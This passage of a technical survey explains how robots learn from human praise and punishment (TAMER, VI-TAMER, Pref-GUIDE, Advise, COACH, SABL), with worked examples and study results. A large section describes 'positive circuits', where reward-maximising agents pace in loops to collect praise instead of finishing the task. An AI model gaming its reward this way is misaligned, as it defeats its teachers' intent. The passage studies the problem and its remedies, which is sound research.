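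Teaching every step also takes a lot of work, and *CueLearner* lists the number of human judgements needed as the main drawback of TAMER and related methods. If the robot never reaches part of the task, the teacher cannot judge its behaviour there. A designer could make the robot try everything by having it initially predict a high reward for every action, but Li and colleagues warn that this might exhaust and frustrate the teacher, since the robot may not respond to her feedback for a long time.

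The researchers instead had the teacher demonstrate the route once, and used the demonstration to set the initial reward model. The robot then needed significantly less feedback to learn the best route through a 30-cell grid. At γ = 0, the negative share of that feedback fell from 82 to 70 per cent. However, one of the researchers did all the teaching, so the experiment does not show how tired an ordinary teacher would get.

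A programmed reward can also make up for scarce feedback. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from a rough programmed reward and corrects it with human judgements. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about which of two clips showed a robot doing better at opening a window. With so few answers, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, an existing method that learns from such comparisons. The screen also showed each clip's total reward, which may have influenced the volunteers. They answered on request instead of sending scores live.

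### Standards that drift

A teacher's standards may change as the robot improves. The original TAMER can partly follow such changes, because each update gives recent feedback more weight than old feedback. Deep TAMER is less suited to this, since it stores all feedback and keeps training on the oldest. GUIDE's model of the teacher has the same weakness, as it fits one function to all her scores.

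Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for drift in the recordings of the 50 GUIDE teachers. They picked out short clips that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the same person often gave them very different scores. They attribute this to people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. A lapse of attention could produce the same pattern, so the clips are stronger evidence of inconsistent scoring than of its cause.

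Their remedy is to keep the order of the scores and discard their level. To see how the level can mislead a model, suppose a teacher first gives exploring +0.6 and standing still +0.1, then becomes stricter and gives them −0.2 and −0.7. She prefers exploring throughout. But if 90 per cent of the standing still happens early and 90 per cent of the exploring happens late, the average score is 0.02 for standing still and −0.12 for exploring, and a model that fits the scores learns to prefer standing still.

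Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only clips from the same 5 seconds. Ten clips in a row give 45 pairs, and the algorithm treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range. It then fits a reward model r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the predicted rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the probability is about 0.60. It makes no difference if the teacher becomes more or less generous overall, because the change affects both clips in a pair. If she changes her mind about which behaviour is better, early and late pairs will still contradict each other.

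Ji and Chen tested the new models in the phase after the teacher leaves, starting from the agents that the GUIDE participants had already taught. With the 15 teachers who scored highest on tests of skills such as spatial reasoning and reaction speed, the comparisons worked better than GUIDE's imitated scores in all three games. Comparing scores within a short window cannot correct feedback that is mostly noise, and with all 50 teachers the comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure.

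A second version therefore trains a separate model for each of the 50 teachers, and the models vote on every pair of clips. The share of votes becomes the label for a new model. This version performed best in all three games, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. Voting could work here because all the teachers had the same task in mind. It would not teach a household robot where its owner wants her cups, since other people's votes could outweigh hers.

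## Why a robot rewarded by a person may avoid the goal

In a task that ends at a goal, raising a TAMER robot's discount factor can stop the robot from ever getting there. The change is appealing because the robot would add up the human reward it expects along a whole route and could work out some of the steps for itself, so its teacher might not have to praise every correct move.

Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a conference paper that preceded their longer article. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting state and earns more human reward than punishment on each lap. Such loops are harmful when the teacher rewards more than she punishes and reaching the goal ends the reward.

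### More praise than punishment

Most of Sophie's teachers favoured praise from the start, and 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Knox and Stone found the same bias in the earlier TAMER experiments with Tetris and the mountain car. Of the 46 teachers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines gave more praise than punishment.

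Knox and Stone call this balance "reward positivity". Their figures come from robots that discounted later rewards heavily, with a discount factor γ of 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. Teachers might behave differently with a robot that plans further ahead.

### Pacing in front of the goal

Suppose the teacher of the three-cell corridor robot gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back. The robot is in cell 2, next to the goal. If it moves forward, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it steps back to cell 1, returns to cell 2 and repeats this forever, it earns −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1 and so on. Its return is then

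−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82. The policy that maximises the teacher's reward then never finishes the task, even though each reward was a sensible judgement of the step she had just seen.

The table compares the returns from cell 2. Its last column is for the continuing version of the task, in which the robot goes back to cell 0 after reaching the goal and keeps receiving rewards.

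| γ | Pacing forever | Finishing, episodic task | Reaching the goal again and again, continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | 100 |

A bigger reward at the goal helps only if γ is below 1. If the teacher sends 10 for the last step instead of 1, the crossover moves to a γ between 0.97 and 0.98. At γ = 0.99 she would have to send about 25, by pressing a 1-point key 25 times. At γ = 1, no finite reward for finishing is enough, because pacing earns another 0.5 on every lap without limit.

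The crossover also depends on how the trainer responds to steps away from the goal. If she ignores them, like the woman in Knox and Stone's example, who rewards only actions that bring the robot closer, the crossover falls to about 0.62. If she punishes a step back as strongly as she praises a step forward, the rewards in each lap add up to 0, and the robot no longer gains by circling.

Engineers had already encountered such loops in rewards they wrote themselves. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had connected them with human reward, and the discount factors in earlier work may help explain why. Apart from TAMER, they list six projects that taught agents by human reward, and five of these used a discount factor (γ) between 0.7 and 0.9. The sixth, which trained the controller of a prosthesis, used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for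 about 13 per cent of its value. All six projects discounted future reward fairly heavily, and no one had pointed out the pattern.

### Nineteen teachers and a mountain car

In their first experiment, Knox and Stone reused the reward models of the 19 mountain-car teachers. They kept each model fixed and had an agent learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, using a version of SARSA(λ). An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

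By the last 500 episodes, the agents with γ = 1 had the worst possible score with all 19 models, using up the 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents had learned to maximise the reward, which kept them away from the top. When the researchers watched five of the agents with γ = 1, each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

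With a discount factor of γ = 1, the agents did well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, and then quickly dropped to the worst score. A short test could therefore have made a high discount factor look safe.

These teachers had taught a myopic agent, though. They never saw the car drive in circles and had no chance to respond.

### VI-TAMER

To give teachers that chance, Knox and Stone needed an agent that plans ahead while the lesson is still going on. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, fits a reward model to the teacher's key presses just as TAMER does. At the same time it runs value iteration, a standard planning method that sweeps through all the states and updates an estimate V(s) of the best return from each one:

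V(s) ← max [R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)]

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The robot then takes the action that maximizes the expression in brackets. To do this, it has to know the transition function T, which TAMER does not need.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the robot turns away from the goal after two sweeps, assuming the reward model has learned +1 and −0.5, all the V(s) start at 0, and the algorithm updates cells 0, 1 and 2 in that order. In the first sweep, V for cell 1 becomes 1. Moving forward from cell 2 is worth 1, and moving back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. In the second sweep, V for cell 1 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so moving back from cell 2 is now worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, which is more than moving forward.

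Knox and Stone ran a sweep to update the robot's plan every 20 milliseconds, or 40 times per move, so the plan lagged behind the reward model by a few moves at most. If such a robot stays away from the goal, the cause is therefore the quantity it maximises rather than poor planning.

In the second experiment, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in the 30-cell grid, where the shortest route takes 19 moves. They were asked to teach it to get there as fast as possible and could choose what rewards to give. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The lesson ended once the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. After some people were excluded, including those who had given almost no feedback, 42 teachers remained, with seven to ten for each discount factor.

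Success fell steadily as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer robots reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, while the difference at 0.7 could be due to chance. Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal had the highest ratios of praise to punishment. The highest ratio at which a robot still reached the goal also fell as γ rose. Without positive circuits, it would be hard to explain why the least successful robots received the most praise relative to punishment.

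Because the grid has a finite number of cells, Knox and Stone could check every reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 per cent. (The preview of results in their longer article gives 86.6 per cent, which does not match this count.) Half of the teachers who mostly punished had also created one. In the seven models without a circuit, the teacher had punished much more than praised, giving less than 0.63 points of praise for every point of punishment.

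### Whether teachers break the loop

At γ = 0 every teacher gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment, so people apparently react when a robot wanders off. One teacher in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This raises the question of whether teachers would remove the circuits given enough time.

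*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) looked for positive circuits in a different task. In a yard of nine tiles, a virtual dog had to walk a four-move path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, people chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves by different dogs, covering every possible move in the yard. Ho and colleagues added up the responses along a six-move loop that follows the path almost to the house and returns through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a fuller account of the project from 2019, reports that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed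 by four praises to no response at all. Most people therefore gave rewards that, by their own account of what dogs like, could make such a loop worth walking.

Teachers cut back on praise once the dog knows the way, but slowly. In the second experiment, 37 people taught one dog for eight "days". The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, behaved perfectly for two days and then walked the loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. When Ho and colleagues repeated this with 41 people and seven perfect days before the loop, the average fell to +0.19, not reliably different from 0. The average reward for correct steps along the path was still positive, so shorter loops could still have earned a positive total.

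The dogs in these experiments did not learn from the feedback, but three further experiments, with 180 people each, used real learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised the teacher's reward, while others treated it as a judgement of whether the move was correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were far more successful at getting the second kind to go into the house. The reward-maximising learners often collected praise along the path instead. Reward-maximising learners that planned ahead with a model of the yard succeeded less often than those that learned by trial and error, which is expected if better planning makes it easier to find a circuit.

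People did not reduce their rewards for correct steps along the path when the learner was exploiting those rewards. Such a learner could still be taught the task. A simulated teacher succeeded with every algorithm by rewarding only the step into the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path.

The two groups measured different things, so their results are compatible. Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and punishment, which can become more negative simply because a wandering robot makes more mistakes. Ho and colleagues measured the rewards for correct steps. Their experiments used a small yard and lasted at most 13 "days", and a teacher who lives with a robot for months might learn more about it. But the experiments are good evidence that people don't spontaneously give the kind of reward that a reward-maximising robot needs.

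The last three experiments show that a time limit does not solve the problem either, since each "day" ended after ten moves if the dog had not gone in. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2 with five moves left and γ = 1. Going straight to the goal earns only 1, while stepping back and forward twice and then finishing earns a total of 2, so the robot delays reaching the goal until its last move.

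### Letting the robot start again

Knox and Stone's main remedy was to turn the episodic task into a continuing one. In the corridor, the robot then earns +1 on every step of every trip to the goal, while pacing earns an average of 0.25 per step. The last column of the table shows that repeated trips to the goal beat pacing at every discount factor.

Making the task continuing also removes the effect of a teacher's general generosity. If she adds the same amount c to every reward, every policy's return rises by c/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, so the policies keep the same ranking. In an episodic task, a policy that takes longer to finish collects c more often, so the ranking can change.

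In the third experiment, 107 people taught the continuing version of the grid task. The discount factors below 1 now gave similar results, with the largest share of robots reaching the goal five times at γ = 0.99. Results were worst at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a continuing task because total reward grows without limit. Praise was no longer a sign of failure, since in the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful robots had received relatively more of it. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful case of a robot learning from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

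They then tested whether looking ahead had helped, using only the robots that had reached the goal five times in the lesson. Each robot started from ten different cells off the best route, which some robots may never have visited. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells within 100 moves. Robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often.

In a second test, an obstacle blocked the best route two cells below the goal. Nine of the 19 robots trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A myopic robot has learned only which moves its teacher rewarded, and those moves led to the obstacle. A robot that plans ahead can also use what it has learned about the reward at the end. The first test is weaker evidence, because robots trained at different discount factors may have explored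 different parts of the grid during the lesson.

Restarting does not help with every style of teaching. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 16 of the 39 people were in a group that tended to praise any move along the path, even one away from the house. Such a teacher would give the corridor robot +1 for every move between cells. Pacing and walking to the goal would then both average +1 per step, so the robot would have no reason to choose the goal even in a continuing task.

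### When the robot cannot plan over every state

VI-TAMER can sweep through 30 cells 40 times per move. A household robot has far too many states for this, so it would have to concentrate on those it can reach soon. Many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA(λ), share this bias toward nearby states.

For the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which updates its estimates along imagined sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current position. They compared aVI-TAMER with VI-TAMER on the continuing grid task, with γ set to 0.99. Half of the robots with VI-TAMER had reached the goal by about move 70, compared with about move 250 for aVI-TAMER. Far fewer robots with aVI-TAMER reached the goal ten times.

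Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again the cause. All the estimates start at 0. If the teacher mostly praises, the places the robot has already visited soon have positive estimates, while those it has not considered stay at 0, so the robot keeps to the places it has visited. Because it doesn't get near the goal, the teacher cannot praise its moves there, and the robot never forms the estimates that would lead it to the goal. Maps of the estimates support this explanation, since cells far from the robot's past route were often still at 0.

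With aVI-TAMER, making the task continuing did not clearly improve overall success, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. After completing the route in the fewest possible moves, the robot relapsed in 4 of 11 cases in the continuing task and 7 of 9 in the episodic one, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The fifth experiment used the 19 mountain-car models again, in a continuing version of the task. The cars reached the top sooner than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But they still did best at γ = 0.7 and very badly above 0.9. This could be because SARSA(λ) also has a local bias or because the teachers had originally taught a myopic agent, and the experiment doesn't show which.

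The sixth experiment added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the episode. In the continuing version, it sent the robot back to the start, as reaching the goal did. The experiment had 59 teachers and again used a γ of 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing task had the best results on every measure, clearly ahead of VI-TAMER in the episodic task.

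In the episodic task, however, the robots with aVI-TAMER reached the goal ten times more often than those with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone think aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. Ho and colleagues' planning learners fit the same pattern. When a reward leads the robot away from the task, a more capable algorithm can make its behaviour worse, so upgrading the planner may expose a problem that went unnoticed with the old one.

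Knox and Stone therefore recommend a myopic robot for present applications, where local bias is hard to avoid, and continuing tasks with a high γ for research. Myopia is safer, but as the earlier example showed, it leaves the robot with little guidance when its usual route is blocked.

### Sending only punishment

A designer could also keep the task episodic and make sure no reward is positive. If the algorithm subtracts 1 from each of the teacher's rewards in the corridor, a step forward earns 0 and a step back earns −1.5. Every lap of pacing loses points, so the robot goes straight to the goal at any discount factor.

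All-negative reward works only if every state that ends the run is a good one. Suppose a flight of stairs replaces the wall behind cell 0, and the robot loses 1 point on every step. From cell 0 it can fall down the stairs for a return of −1 or walk to the goal for −3 (with γ = 1), so falling gives the higher return. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative reward for this reason. The designer would have to know in advance that the task has no failure states, and the teacher could no longer decide which endings are desirable. Knox and Stone meant the pit in their last experiment to represent tasks that can end in failure, such as driving somewhere without crashing.

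Another option is to keep rewarding the robot after it reaches the goal, as if it had moved on to another rewarding activity. Knox and Stone did not test this separately. They note that a continuing task has the same effect as giving the robot, after it reaches the goal, the reward it would expect to earn by starting again.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Some added rewards cannot create a positive circuit at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which concerns extra rewards that engineers add to a programmed reward to speed up learning. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward for moving from s to s′:

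F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, the robot gains the difference in potential when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. Around any loop that visits states A, B and C and returns to A, the added rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so a lap earns nothing.

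In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives −3, −2 and −1 for the three cells and 0 for the goal. With γ = 1, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1. No potential could produce the teacher's rewards of +1 and −0.5, because they leave a gain of 0.5 per lap. To match a potential, she would have to take away exactly as much for every detour as she had given for the progress it undid. In a building with many routes, the rewards along any two routes between the same two rooms would also have to add up to the same total. A person who reacts to one move at a time cannot keep track of the totals needed to meet these conditions.

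The result also holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9 and the same potential, a step back from cell 2 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and the step forward again earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Pacing forever has a shaping return of (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 1. Finishing from cell 2 also earns 1. Since the shaping reward adds the same amount to both, finishing is still better because of the programmed reward of −1 per step.

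Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, adding any other kind of reward may change the best policy. It does not always do so. For example, the teacher's +1 and −0.5 do not change it in the corridor at γ = 0.75. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

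A human teacher could rate places instead of moves, and her ratings could serve as the potential Φ. The robot could then earn nothing extra by going in circles, however generous she was. But her ratings could only supplement a programmed reward, not replace it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a robot with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. Her ratings would therefore give the robot a head start, and experience would correct them where they were wrong. If they were the robot's only source of reward, pacing and finishing would be worth the same, as in the calculation above, and the robot would have no lasting reason to go to the goal.

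## Reading feedback as a judgement of the action

A robot can avoid positive circuits by treating "good" only as evidence that the last action was right, because it then doesn't add up praise. TAMER with γ = 0 is close to this, but it still predicts the size of each reward.

### Counting "right" and "wrong"

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) ignores the size of the human's reward. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each button press as a label of "right" or "wrong" for the action just taken. It describes the teacher with one number, her consistency C, which is the probability that a label matches what she knows to be the right action.

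Suppose she has called an action right r times and wrong w times. If the action is optimal, the probability of that record is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is not, the two factors swap places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), with Δ = r − w

For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give the same result as two "right" labels. At C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels arrive.

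The formula looks at each action separately, so two actions in one cell could both appear optimal. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has a single action in mind for each state, in which case praise for one action counts against the others:

π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The sign ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. Meanwhile, the robot learns from a programmed reward with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each Q(s, a) instead of a single estimate. By drawing samples and counting how often each action comes out on top, the robot obtains its own policy π_R. It then multiplies the two:

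π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) · π_F(s, a)

Suppose the corridor robot's own experience in cell 1 gives forward a probability of 0.4 and back 0.6, and the teacher has given forward two net "right" labels. With C = 0.8, π_F is 0.94 for forward and 0.06 for back, and multiplying the two distributions and normalizing raises the probability of forward to 0.91. With C = 0.6, the same labels raise it only to 0.60. The teacher's influence depends on how informative the labels are, so it needs no separate parameter like the β in Knox and Stone's combinations. Multiplying is correct only if the two sources of evidence are independent.

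In comments published by the NeurIPS conference, an anonymous reviewer objected that counting labels turns them back into values. The count is a number, but the robot never adds up these counts along a route.

### Four methods, one simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. All four used the same Bayesian Q-learning and the same simulated teacher, whose labels came from a list of the best action in each state. The researchers varied how often the teacher responded and how often it was right. In the table, 0 is the total reward over 300 games without a teacher, and 1 would be a gain equal to the maximum possible reward.

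| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Labels one action in ten, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% right | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
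| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Labels every action, 55% right | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

(The original column headings contradict each other about which results belong to the rare labels and which to the unreliable ones. The assignment here follows the article's discussion.)

Action biasing outperformed reward shaping, as it had for Knox and Stone, but control sharing performed worst throughout. Griffith and colleagues explain that control sharing follows either the teacher or the robot's own policy at each step, so it cannot combine the two. Reward shaping again produced loops, with Pac-Man moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

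The comparison favours Advise in two ways. The researchers gave Advise the true value of C, but tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and kept those settings for the imperfect ones. The simulated teacher also responded without delay and made mistakes exactly as the formula assumes. When the true C was 0.8 and Advise used 0.55, most of the benefit disappeared. Using 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can leave the robot with a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

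*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people. Everyone judged the same recorded Pac-Man games, and a new agent then played 1,000 games using their labels, with C set to 0.7. On one board, the average score was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with people. On the other, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher accepted only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several ways. Assuming one right action per state can therefore lower the agent's score even when the teacher gives every label as intended.

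Both studies used tables with an entry for every state. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, trained a neural network to generalise the labels to unfamiliar states. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Praise for improvement

Advise gives early and late labels the same weight. This makes sense only if the teacher's judgement of an action doesn't depend on how the robot usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with people recruited online, who taught a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green tiles.

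Each person first learned that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, then watched it walk to the goal three times. On the first two walks, a bad dog cut through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of this third walk averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

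MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then continuing with the robot's current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose. Suppose the corridor robot in cell 1 can also wait for a step. If γ = 1 and the robot behaves perfectly afterwards, the returns are −1 for moving forward, −2 for waiting and −3 for moving back.

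| Robot's habit in cell 1 | V | Advantage of forward | Advantage of waiting | Advantage of back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always back | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Each action equally often | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nearly always forward | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A teacher praises a robot for waiting when the robot usually goes back, but disapproves of waiting once the robot usually goes forward. The teacher also praises the best action less as the robot takes it more often.

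Real teachers fit the formula only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet the teachers who watched this gave the lowest scores. Ho and colleagues' teachers still praised correct steps after seven perfect days. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence for this formula.

### COACH

An actor-critic algorithm stores a policy and, separately, an estimate of the value of each state. It uses the second to calculate how much better than expected a step turned out, and adjusts the policy accordingly. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), discards the value estimate and puts the teacher's feedback f in its place:

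θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops frequent actions from gaining an advantage merely because they receive more updates.

Suppose θ holds one preference for forward and one for back, both 0, and the robot converts preferences into probabilities with the exponential formula that Pref-GUIDE uses for clips. Each action then starts with a probability of 0.5. If the robot moves forward and receives a +1, with α = 0.2, the preference for forward rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the preference for back falls by 0.1. The probability of forward rises to 0.55.

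If f equals the advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. They also work with a generous teacher, because adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. The algorithm assigned feedback to the action six steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and used an eligibility trace to spread the feedback over earlier actions. This trace is a running sum of past update directions that shrinks at every step.

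For a reward of +1 or −1, the trace lost half its strength in about 0.45 seconds. For +4, it kept about 70 per cent of its strength after two minutes, so the teacher could reward a whole sequence of actions. To do this, she taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then sent +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but failed at the two that combined simpler ones. It also unlearned behaviour it had been rewarded for. In a scenario built to show this, a burst of presses taught the robot to stay still near the ball, and other presses taught it to approach the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed, but after a single rewarding press it drove off. The single press was a smaller label than the burst, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for moving. In COACH, by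 contrast, any praise makes the action more likely. These demonstrations used one expert teacher, so they do not show how well an ordinary owner would do.

Long traces also carry a risk because they credit earlier actions with later praise, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, with the trace's decay rate acting as the discount factor. This does no harm if feedback equals the advantage, because the advantages of the robot's own later actions average 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that COACH with traces converges. If a teacher keeps praising every correct step, the feedback does not equal the advantage, and a slowly fading trace could bring positive circuits back.

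### What silence means

Advise and COACH learn nothing from a trainer's silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this wastes information. Many dog trainers reward correct behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a withheld treat is evidence that the dog made a mistake.

Their model has three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was wrong, with probability μ₋. Therefore

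P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The table applies these formulas with ε = 0.05 to a robot that starts with a probability of 0.5 that its action was right.

| Teacher's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence \| right) | P(silence \| wrong) | Probability of "right" after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
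| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) updates its belief about the right action this way and needs to know the teacher's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers the habit. Suppose explicit feedback has already settled the right action in cells 0 and 1. If the teacher often ignored mistakes there but rarely ignored correct moves, her silence in cell 2 probably means disapproval. I-SABL treats μ₊ and μ₋ as unknown and averages over their possible values, and for each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

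score = a · (rewards − punishments) + b · silences

The weight b is positive if this teacher's silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues had people teach an agent to run towards objects that approached from 12 directions. In 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 teachers mostly rewarded, 93 responded to both right and wrong actions, and six mostly punished. However, the researchers had deliberately recruited dog trainers. Among paid online workers, teachers responded to both right and wrong actions in about 86 per cent of sessions.

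In one study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that treated feedback as numeric reward and averaged it. In a second study, with more experienced dog trainers, I-SABL succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL, which treated silence as uninformative. In this task, an action never affected which situation came next.

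The researchers tested a sequential task with simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid, where 48 possible goals and four rules about obstacles gave 192 candidate policies. With a teacher who mostly rewarded, I-SABL identified the right policy after 69 steps on average. SABL needed 65 steps when it was given the teacher's habit and 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL was set for a teacher who mostly punished, it failed in most runs, so misreading silence was worse than ignoring it.

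A person's silence may also mean different things at different times. In the first of Loftin and colleagues' studies, volunteers changed from one habit to another halfway through about 15 per cent of sessions. Some began by ignoring mistakes and later punished them, which the model does not allow for.

In Cederborg and colleagues' study, participants were silent after 30 per cent of actions, and agents scored higher when the algorithm counted silence as "right". This was true even when the teachers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded games contained better play than random moves, and labelling every recorded action "right" also beat labelling them all "wrong". Part of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the recorded play, regardless of what the teachers meant by silence.

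### When the teacher can take over

If the teacher can take control, her inaction is easier to interpret, since she could have stopped the robot. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case called Expert Intervention Learning. While the teacher leaves the robot alone, the algorithm treats the robot's state and action as good enough. When she takes over, it treats the situation as bad and uses her driving as a demonstration of how to return to a good one.

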